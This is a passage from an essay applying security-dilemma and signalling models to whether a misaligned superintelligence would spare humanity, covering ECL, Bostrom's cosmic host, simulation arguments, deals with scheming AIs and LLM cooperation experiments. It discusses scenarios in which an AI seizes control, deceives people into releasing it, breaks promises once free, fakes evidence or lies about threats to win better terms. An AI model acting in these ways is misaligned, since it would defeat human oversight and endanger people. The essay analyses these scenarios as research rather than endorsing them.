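The actor can sometimes protect itself without alarming the observer. Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. The coastal state could build walls instead of warships, store grain inland and train its people to leave the harbour quickly.

If such measures protect as well as other arms but leave the chance of attack at 0.2, the nearly equal state gets 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.90, which is better than either of its earlier choices. The far weaker state gains only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 from its better chance of survival, so it should take only measures that cost less than that. Moving grain inland may cost that little, but a ring of forts probably costs more.

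Preparing in secret has little advantage over preparing openly. Suppose the far weaker state arms in secret, with a 30% chance that imperial spies find out. The chance of attack rises to 0.5 if they do and stays at 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.29. The state's payoff is then 0.72, compared with 0.71 from arming openly and 0.81 from cooperating.

A defensive measure can also be good evidence about the islands. If 60% of trustworthy states and 20% of untrustworthy ones would exchange their galleys for a chain across the harbour mouth, the exchange raises the estimate for an island to 0.610, exactly as not arming did. But a harbour chain can also protect raiders returning with their loot. Letting imperial officers inspect the harbour would help to rule that out.

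The empire can make restraint safer too. Jervis discusses a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected it to encourage them to stay, because nobody would have to rush to leave before the others. The empire could similarly leave hostages or treasure with a neutral party and forfeit them if it attacked an unarmed harbour. Fewer honest states would then arm out of fear. If only 10% of them did, and 80% of untrustworthy states still armed, not arming would raise the estimate for an island to 0.625 instead of 0.610, and arming would lower it to 0.445.

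## Humans, a superintelligence and civilizations elsewhere

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. If humans built one and could not control it, it might be to humanity what the empire is to the coastal state. Humanity would then be the actor, the AI the observer, and civilizations elsewhere the third parties. The AI might meet those civilizations one day or only infer that they exist.

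The claim that human conduct would change what an AI expects of other species is mainly an application of the general argument, and nobody can test it without a superintelligence to observe. Writers on AI have discussed humans, superintelligence and distant civilizations, but usually in other roles. Several ask what distant civilizations would conclude about an AI from how it treated its makers, so the AI is the one whose conduct is judged. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) treats humanity and its AI together as the weaker party.

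### What human conduct could tell an AI

Humanity might be the only species the AI knows of that evolved naturally and then built other minds. If the AI starts with the empire's beliefs, its estimates change as the empire's did with the coastal state. The probability it assigns to an unknown species treating such minds fairly rises from 0.55 to 0.664 if humans sincerely do so, and falls to 0.411 if they don't. The AI could then approach other species with less caution in the first case and more in the second.

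One species is a small sample, however. The AI may have millions of records of how people treated AI systems, animals and one another, but all of them describe the same species. Even if these records made the AI almost certain what humans are like, its estimate for an unknown species would stay between 0.411 and 0.664. If it decided that humans were an exception, the estimate would not change.

The records also reduce how much a deliberate human gesture changes the AI's beliefs about other species. Suppose that, given the records, the AI sees only a 10% chance that humans are trustworthy, and therefore a 43.6% chance that another species is. Humans then make a generous gesture that is twice as likely from a trustworthy species as from an untrustworthy one. The AI's estimate for humans rises to 18%, but its estimate for the other species rises only to 45.7%.

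The most informative records may be those from before the AI became powerful. People can mistreat a weak AI with little risk, so fear explains less of their restraint. If only 20% of untrustworthy species would treat AIs well at that stage, good treatment raises the estimate for an unknown species to 0.628. Once the AI could destroy its makers, almost any species would treat it well, so it would learn almost nothing from good treatment. But people can already foresee that a later AI may read about what they do now, so even early kindness could be partly calculated.

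Some of the third parties may be AIs that have displaced their own makers. If half the civilizations elsewhere are such AIs, and human conduct is not evidence about them, the average effect of sincere good treatment falls from 11 percentage points to about 6. The superintelligence would have better evidence about that half than human conduct, because it is such an AI and knows itself very well.

Human conduct might also affect how the AI treats humans, regardless of what it expects of anyone else. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals, suggests that AIs that have acquired a sense of justice could be better disposed towards people who took AI welfare seriously than towards people who were indifferent to it. This effect would be closer to ordinary reciprocity, and it requires the AI to care about justice or reciprocity.

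### How distant civilizations might protect humans

Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* considers what a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might do if it accepted ECL. ECL is the idea that an agent has reason to help distant agents' values because its choice is evidence that similar agents will choose the same way. Such an AI might give humanity a utopia the size of the solar system instead of killing everyone, because some distant agents would want that and the AI hopes they will promote its values in return.

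For this to work, some distant actor must care about what happens far beyond its own reach. It must also prefer the survival of civilizations that have not yet built advanced AI to any other use of the same resources. General benevolence might not be enough, because a civilization that only wanted as much happiness as possible might prefer the AI to fill the solar system with happy digital minds.

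One argument for the idea is that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans. Forethought notes that the solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources within reach, and that an AI could probably use few resources to build a surveillance system that stops humans from competing with it. Forethought considers it "reasonably likely" that trade with distant civilizations would lead a misaligned AI to spare people. This would be less likely if the AI wanted to harm humans or cared a great deal about what happened on Earth in the next few years, because sparing them would then mean giving up more of what it wanted.

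An AI that accepted ECL might also benefit distant civilizations by trading with them and avoiding conflict. People could therefore have a reason to influence how an AI deals with others, even if it is misaligned. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden estimates how much ECL adds to that reason.

His model starts from *f*, the value people place on a benefit to a random civilization, as a fraction of the value they place on an equal benefit to their own values. It is above zero because their values partly overlap with others'. He guesses that *f* is about 18%. He also guesses that a human choice is a third as much evidence about civilizations that don't share human values as about those that do. On these assumptions, ECL multiplies the importance of benefiting a random civilization by

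1 + (1/3) × (1 − *f*)/*f*,

which is about 2.5. The benefit is then worth about 45% as much as an equal benefit to people's own values.

The result depends heavily on both guesses. If *f* were one third, the multiplier would be about 1.7. If *f* were 10% and human choices were equally good evidence about everyone, it would be 10. Finnveden gives a range of 1.5 to 10 and warns readers not to take the inputs too seriously. He thinks counting distant misaligned AIs as partners would at most double the value, because human choices are probably weaker evidence about AIs' choices than about those of evolved aliens.

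Learning what others will do removes an evidential reason to cooperate with them, as Finnveden also notes. A superintelligence that worked out what distant civilizations were doing might therefore lose its reason to cooperate with them, and so lose a reason to spare humans.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entity or group of entities whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. It might include very old civilizations, superintelligences, gods or the operators of a computer simulation in which humans live. He thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. For example, the universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilizations, even if none is near Earth.

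The host may care about places it doesn't control, and one of the reasons Bostrom gives has the same three-party structure as the running example. One member of the host may want a human to act in a certain way because a second member will model what the human does and then change how it treats something the first member cares about. Host members could also influence humans indirectly, by making their own conduct in places humans care about depend on how they expect humans to act.

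If the host has shared norms, humans may have a prudential reason to follow them, since the host could affect human interests. Bostrom thinks humans may have moral reasons too. He compares them to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment whose companions want the window open. The passenger may have a duty to respect their wishes, even if he is strong enough to close it.

Bostrom concludes that humans should make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms and doesn't insist on getting its way. The host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its goals. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, and an AI that was as easy to satisfy would leave plenty for others. If misaligned AIs tend to want unlimited resources, the host may therefore prefer humans to solve alignment. But if almost all misaligned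 AIs end up with the same goal and make up most of the host, they might welcome another one.

He also tentatively suggests that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, because an AI that understood cosmic norms would be better able to act on them than people are. If so, the host might dislike long delays that raised the chance of humans never building one. Whether the host would want one depends on what the new AI would be like, since a quarrelsome one could be worse for the host than none.

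Bostrom doesn't argue that human conduct would change what the host expects of other young civilizations, and the effect would probably be small. If a host had already watched a thousand such civilizations and used Laplace's rule of succession, good conduct by humans would raise its estimate for the next one by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A host that simulated human history might know what humans would do before they did it. Humans could still have other reasons to behave well.

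The larger difficulty is working out what the norms are. Bostrom accepts that humans often don't know what cosmic norms would require, and that the cosmic host could be anything from a group of rivals to a single unified being. If its members disagree, humans may please one and offend another. If the norms are only what the strongest members can impose, it is harder to see why humans would have a moral reason to follow them and not just a prudential one.

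### An AI that expects to be judged

An AI could not undo destroying its makers. If it later met a civilization that disapproved, it might face retaliation or lose the chance to trade. It may therefore have a reason to keep its makers alive even if it has no use for them. This argument doesn't rely on ECL. It also holds if no aliens exist, as long as the AI thinks they might.

One proposal is to strengthen this motive with a radio message. Humans would warn other civilizations that Earth might soon produce a dangerous AI, and ask them to favour any AI that had treated its creators well. In return, humans would apply the same rule to AIs built elsewhere. If humans aimed the message at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, the AI could go 5 million years without knowing whether anyone had heard it.

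The obvious objection is that the message is very unlikely to get through. It may also be unnecessary, because a civilization able to punish a superintelligence could probably learn about Earth and think of the rule without human help. The proposal's defenders answer that the message only has to make the AI less certain. This reply seems weak if the AI is already uncertain for better reasons.

A more general argument is that every agent should help weaker ones, because it may one day depend on a stronger agent that follows the same rule. An agent that knew it was the strongest would not have this reason. Few agents can be sure of that, but the uncertainty may have little effect in practice, since people seldom treat mosquitoes as if a stronger species were watching.

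Sparing humans may also be weak evidence that a superintelligence is trustworthy, because it is so easy to do. By Spence's condition, treating its makers well distinguishes a trustworthy AI from a ruthless one only if the ruthless one finds it harder. If giving up a solar system is a negligible loss for both, both may do it. If every trustworthy AI and 95% of ruthless ones spared their makers, the makers' survival would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 in favor of trustworthiness, so other civilizations would learn very little from it.

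Distant civilizations might still learn a lot if an AI's makers were dead, because an AI that had killed them to save a negligible amount of resources would probably be untrustworthy. The fear of looking bad could therefore protect humans even if looking good earned the AI almost nothing. The rule in the proposed message would also work if an AI's conduct revealed nothing about its disposition, since the rule rewards AIs for what they did, whatever their reasons. But the AI might fake the evidence or keep a few people alive in misery, and distant civilizations might be unable to tell.

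### Would an AI gain anything by sparing humans?

An agent that cooperates with its copy does so because it gets more of what it wants that way. The same agent would defect against a partner that would cooperate whatever the agent did. So even if advanced AIs would cooperate with their copies, it doesn't follow that they would be generous to humans, though people sometimes infer this.

Humans may well be unable to tell a faithful AI from a treacherous one. Suppose they can decide whether to release an AI, and it promises them half of everything it will control. A faithful AI would keep only the other half, so it does better than a treacherous one only if humans are more than twice as likely to release it. If humans can't tell the two apart, a treacherous AI can expect to keep twice as much. A critic would add that people who understood AIs well enough to tell could probably build one that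 didn't need a bargain.

A smaller promise is easier to make credible. An AI that promised 1% would gain by keeping its word if humans were 1.01 times as likely to release a faithful AI as an unfaithful one. But the AI still has to treat its later decision as connected to what humans saw earlier, like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. An AI that reasoned causally would break its promise once free. It might also trick people into releasing it, and then it would not need to promise anything.

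A related argument involves simulations. Suppose a civilization that has survived its own AI runs simulations of young AIs and rewards those that spare their makers. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might then spare humans too. For example, sparing them might lose the AI one planet if its world is real but gain it ten if its world is simulated. It should then spare them if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above one in eleven.

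The usual objection is that the AI could work out that it was real, because the simulators would have to guess which AIs arise. If they spread their effort over a million equally plausible designs and only one was right, a real AI with that design would have much less reason to think it was simulated. Supporters reply that the simulated AI doesn't have to resemble the real one. Two very different AIs could each be unsure which of them was real, and both would give up a planet.

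It is hard to say who is right, because that depends on whether an AI could tell from its own code and history that it was the kind that arises naturally. A superintelligence would be much better at this than people, but the simulators might be superintelligent too.

Forethought describes a different use of simulations, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested. Humans would simulate AIs that seemed to be deciding whether to give power to an alien intelligence that the AIs had designed. If the simulated AIs empowered an alien intelligence that had itself acted cooperatively, humans might have a reason to empower those AIs. Humans might also be in such a simulation, and might gain power by cooperating. But if an agent suspects that it is being tested, its cooperation is poor evidence of its disposition, as with the empire's drifting ship. Forethought calls the whole idea incredibly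 complicated.

Supporters of these arguments can also point out that sparing humans would take few of a superintelligence's resources. For illustration, if the solar system were 10⁻²⁰ of what the AI controls, and sparing it might earn a reward worth a thousandth of what the AI controls, any chance of the reward above 10⁻¹⁷ would justify sparing it. A superintelligence could still become confident enough to refuse. Starting from even odds, 57 independent observations, each half as likely if the reward exists as if it doesn't, would bring the chance below that threshold. The AI would also have to consider equally remote chances that somebody rewards AIs for killing their makers.

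Distant civilizations might not pay an AI to keep humans alive. The AI could scan people's brains before killing them and sell the records to any aliens who wanted them. Civilizations that wanted more flourishing people could also create them in places they already control, which might take fewer resources than paying an AI to leave Earth alone.

### Deals and promises

Humans may be able to bargain with AIs long before any of them is a superintelligence. Forethought describes a possible period in which misaligned AIs have a credible chance of taking control but humanity can still fight back. A settlement might then leave both sides better off than a conflict would. Humanity in this period would be closer to the nearly equal state in the earlier comparison, which could benefit from preparing, than to the far weaker state, which rarely gained by arming.

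Suppose humans and the AI each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both would do better with a guaranteed split that gives each more than 40%. But if the AI thinks there is only a 60% chance that humans would keep a promise, and expects nothing if they broke it, it would need a promise of at least 67%. Humans would rather fight than give up more than 60%, so no deal is possible until the AI's confidence in human promises reaches two thirds.

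The size of the promise needed also depends on the AI's values. If its satisfaction grew with the square root of its resources, a promise of 56% would be enough at the original level of trust, and humans could offer that much. Forethought lists such diminishing returns to resources among the traits that might make misaligned AIs better partners.

A record of kept promises could therefore prevent a war. The most important third parties may be other people rather than aliens. An AI deciding whether to trust one company could look at how another had treated earlier AIs, much as car buyers seem to have judged BMW by Volkswagen's conduct. AI companies have more in common with one another than humans have with unknown species, so one company's broken promise would probably damage other companies' reputations more than those of civilizations elsewhere.

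A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about making deals with AIs that scheme against their developers suggests that a civilization that broke its promises would "decorrelate" itself from those that keep theirs, and that they would be less willing to trade with it in the context of ECL. A reader objected that it isn't clear how a civilization could decorrelate itself from others like it. In the reader's view, humans breaking their promises to early AIs would be evidence that civilizations in a similar position break theirs too.

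Suppose humans are as unsure about similar civilizations as the nine states were about one another. If humans keep their promise, they should expect 68% of those civilizations to keep theirs. If humans break it, they should expect only 32% to do so. The two choices are equally informative, but breaking the promise is worse news about the other civilizations.

The word "decorrelate" would make more sense if there were two kinds of civilization whose choices were unrelated. By breaking a promise, humans might discover that they were not the promise-keeping kind, and their later choices would then be no evidence of what promise-keepers choose. But the breach would only reveal which kind they had been all along. The promise-keepers would also have to observe or predict the breach before they could refuse to trade because of it, and ECL doesn't require them to do either.

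The same reader doubted that the bad news would matter, since it would matter only if promise-keeping elsewhere made early AIs more willing to trade, and it might not. There could still be a reason to treat AIs well that doesn't depend on how the AIs behave. In some places, agents with other values may hold power over early AIs that happen to share human values, and human generosity would be evidence that those agents are generous too.

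Another reader of the post worried that an early AI might abuse the offer of a deal by lying about the threat from its successors to get better terms. Humans would then have to judge the AI's disposition from conduct that it had a strong incentive to manipulate, just as the empire has to judge the coastal state's.

### Tests of whether language models reason from similarity

Many of these arguments assume that AIs treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do, and researchers have started to test this with language models. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) discusses the theory behind such tests. Standard game theory predicts that machine-learning agents will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Earlier work had shown that they could cooperate if they could read one another's code.

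*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes experiments that gave nine language models a score for how similar they were to the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the models always defected at a score of 0%, cooperated more often as the score rose, and always cooperated at 100%.

An evidential reasoner could behave in roughly this way. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that the other player makes the same choice with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise tosses a coin. An evidential reasoner should cooperate at any score above 43%, while a causal reasoner should defect even at 100%.

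However, the models' answers may have other explanations. A high score might suggest that the experimenter wants cooperation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated even when they were told that a similarity score was unavailable, so merely mentioning an assessment seems to have had some effect.

Similarity was also less useful in other games. Cooperation became very difficult in a public-goods game with more than two players, which is discouraging for arguments that rely on large numbers of civilizations. The similarity score mattered mostly when it was low in the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other player does it too, and in chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. According to the abstract of *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, models differed drastically, although some recent ones behaved consistently across games, payoffs and wordings.

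Without such a score, models seem much less cooperative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned before answering. It also cites a 2025 finding by Li and Shirado that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less. These results are compatible with the similarity experiments, since a model with no information about the other player has little basis for predicting that it will choose the same way.

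A willingness to cooperate with similar agents may also not be enough. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) deals with agents that influence each other without communicating or having any other causal contact. Commenting on related experiments, Chan argued that different models also need other, possibly quite advanced, abilities to cooperate with each other. Other models could exploit a model that merely expected them to reason as it did, and he saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

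This gives humans little reason to expect that they would be the ones to benefit. A model that cooperates more with agents that resemble it might favour other AIs over people. A misaligned superintelligence with the same tendency could see distant AIs as its natural partners, and it would spare humans for those AIs' sake only if some of them wanted humans alive.
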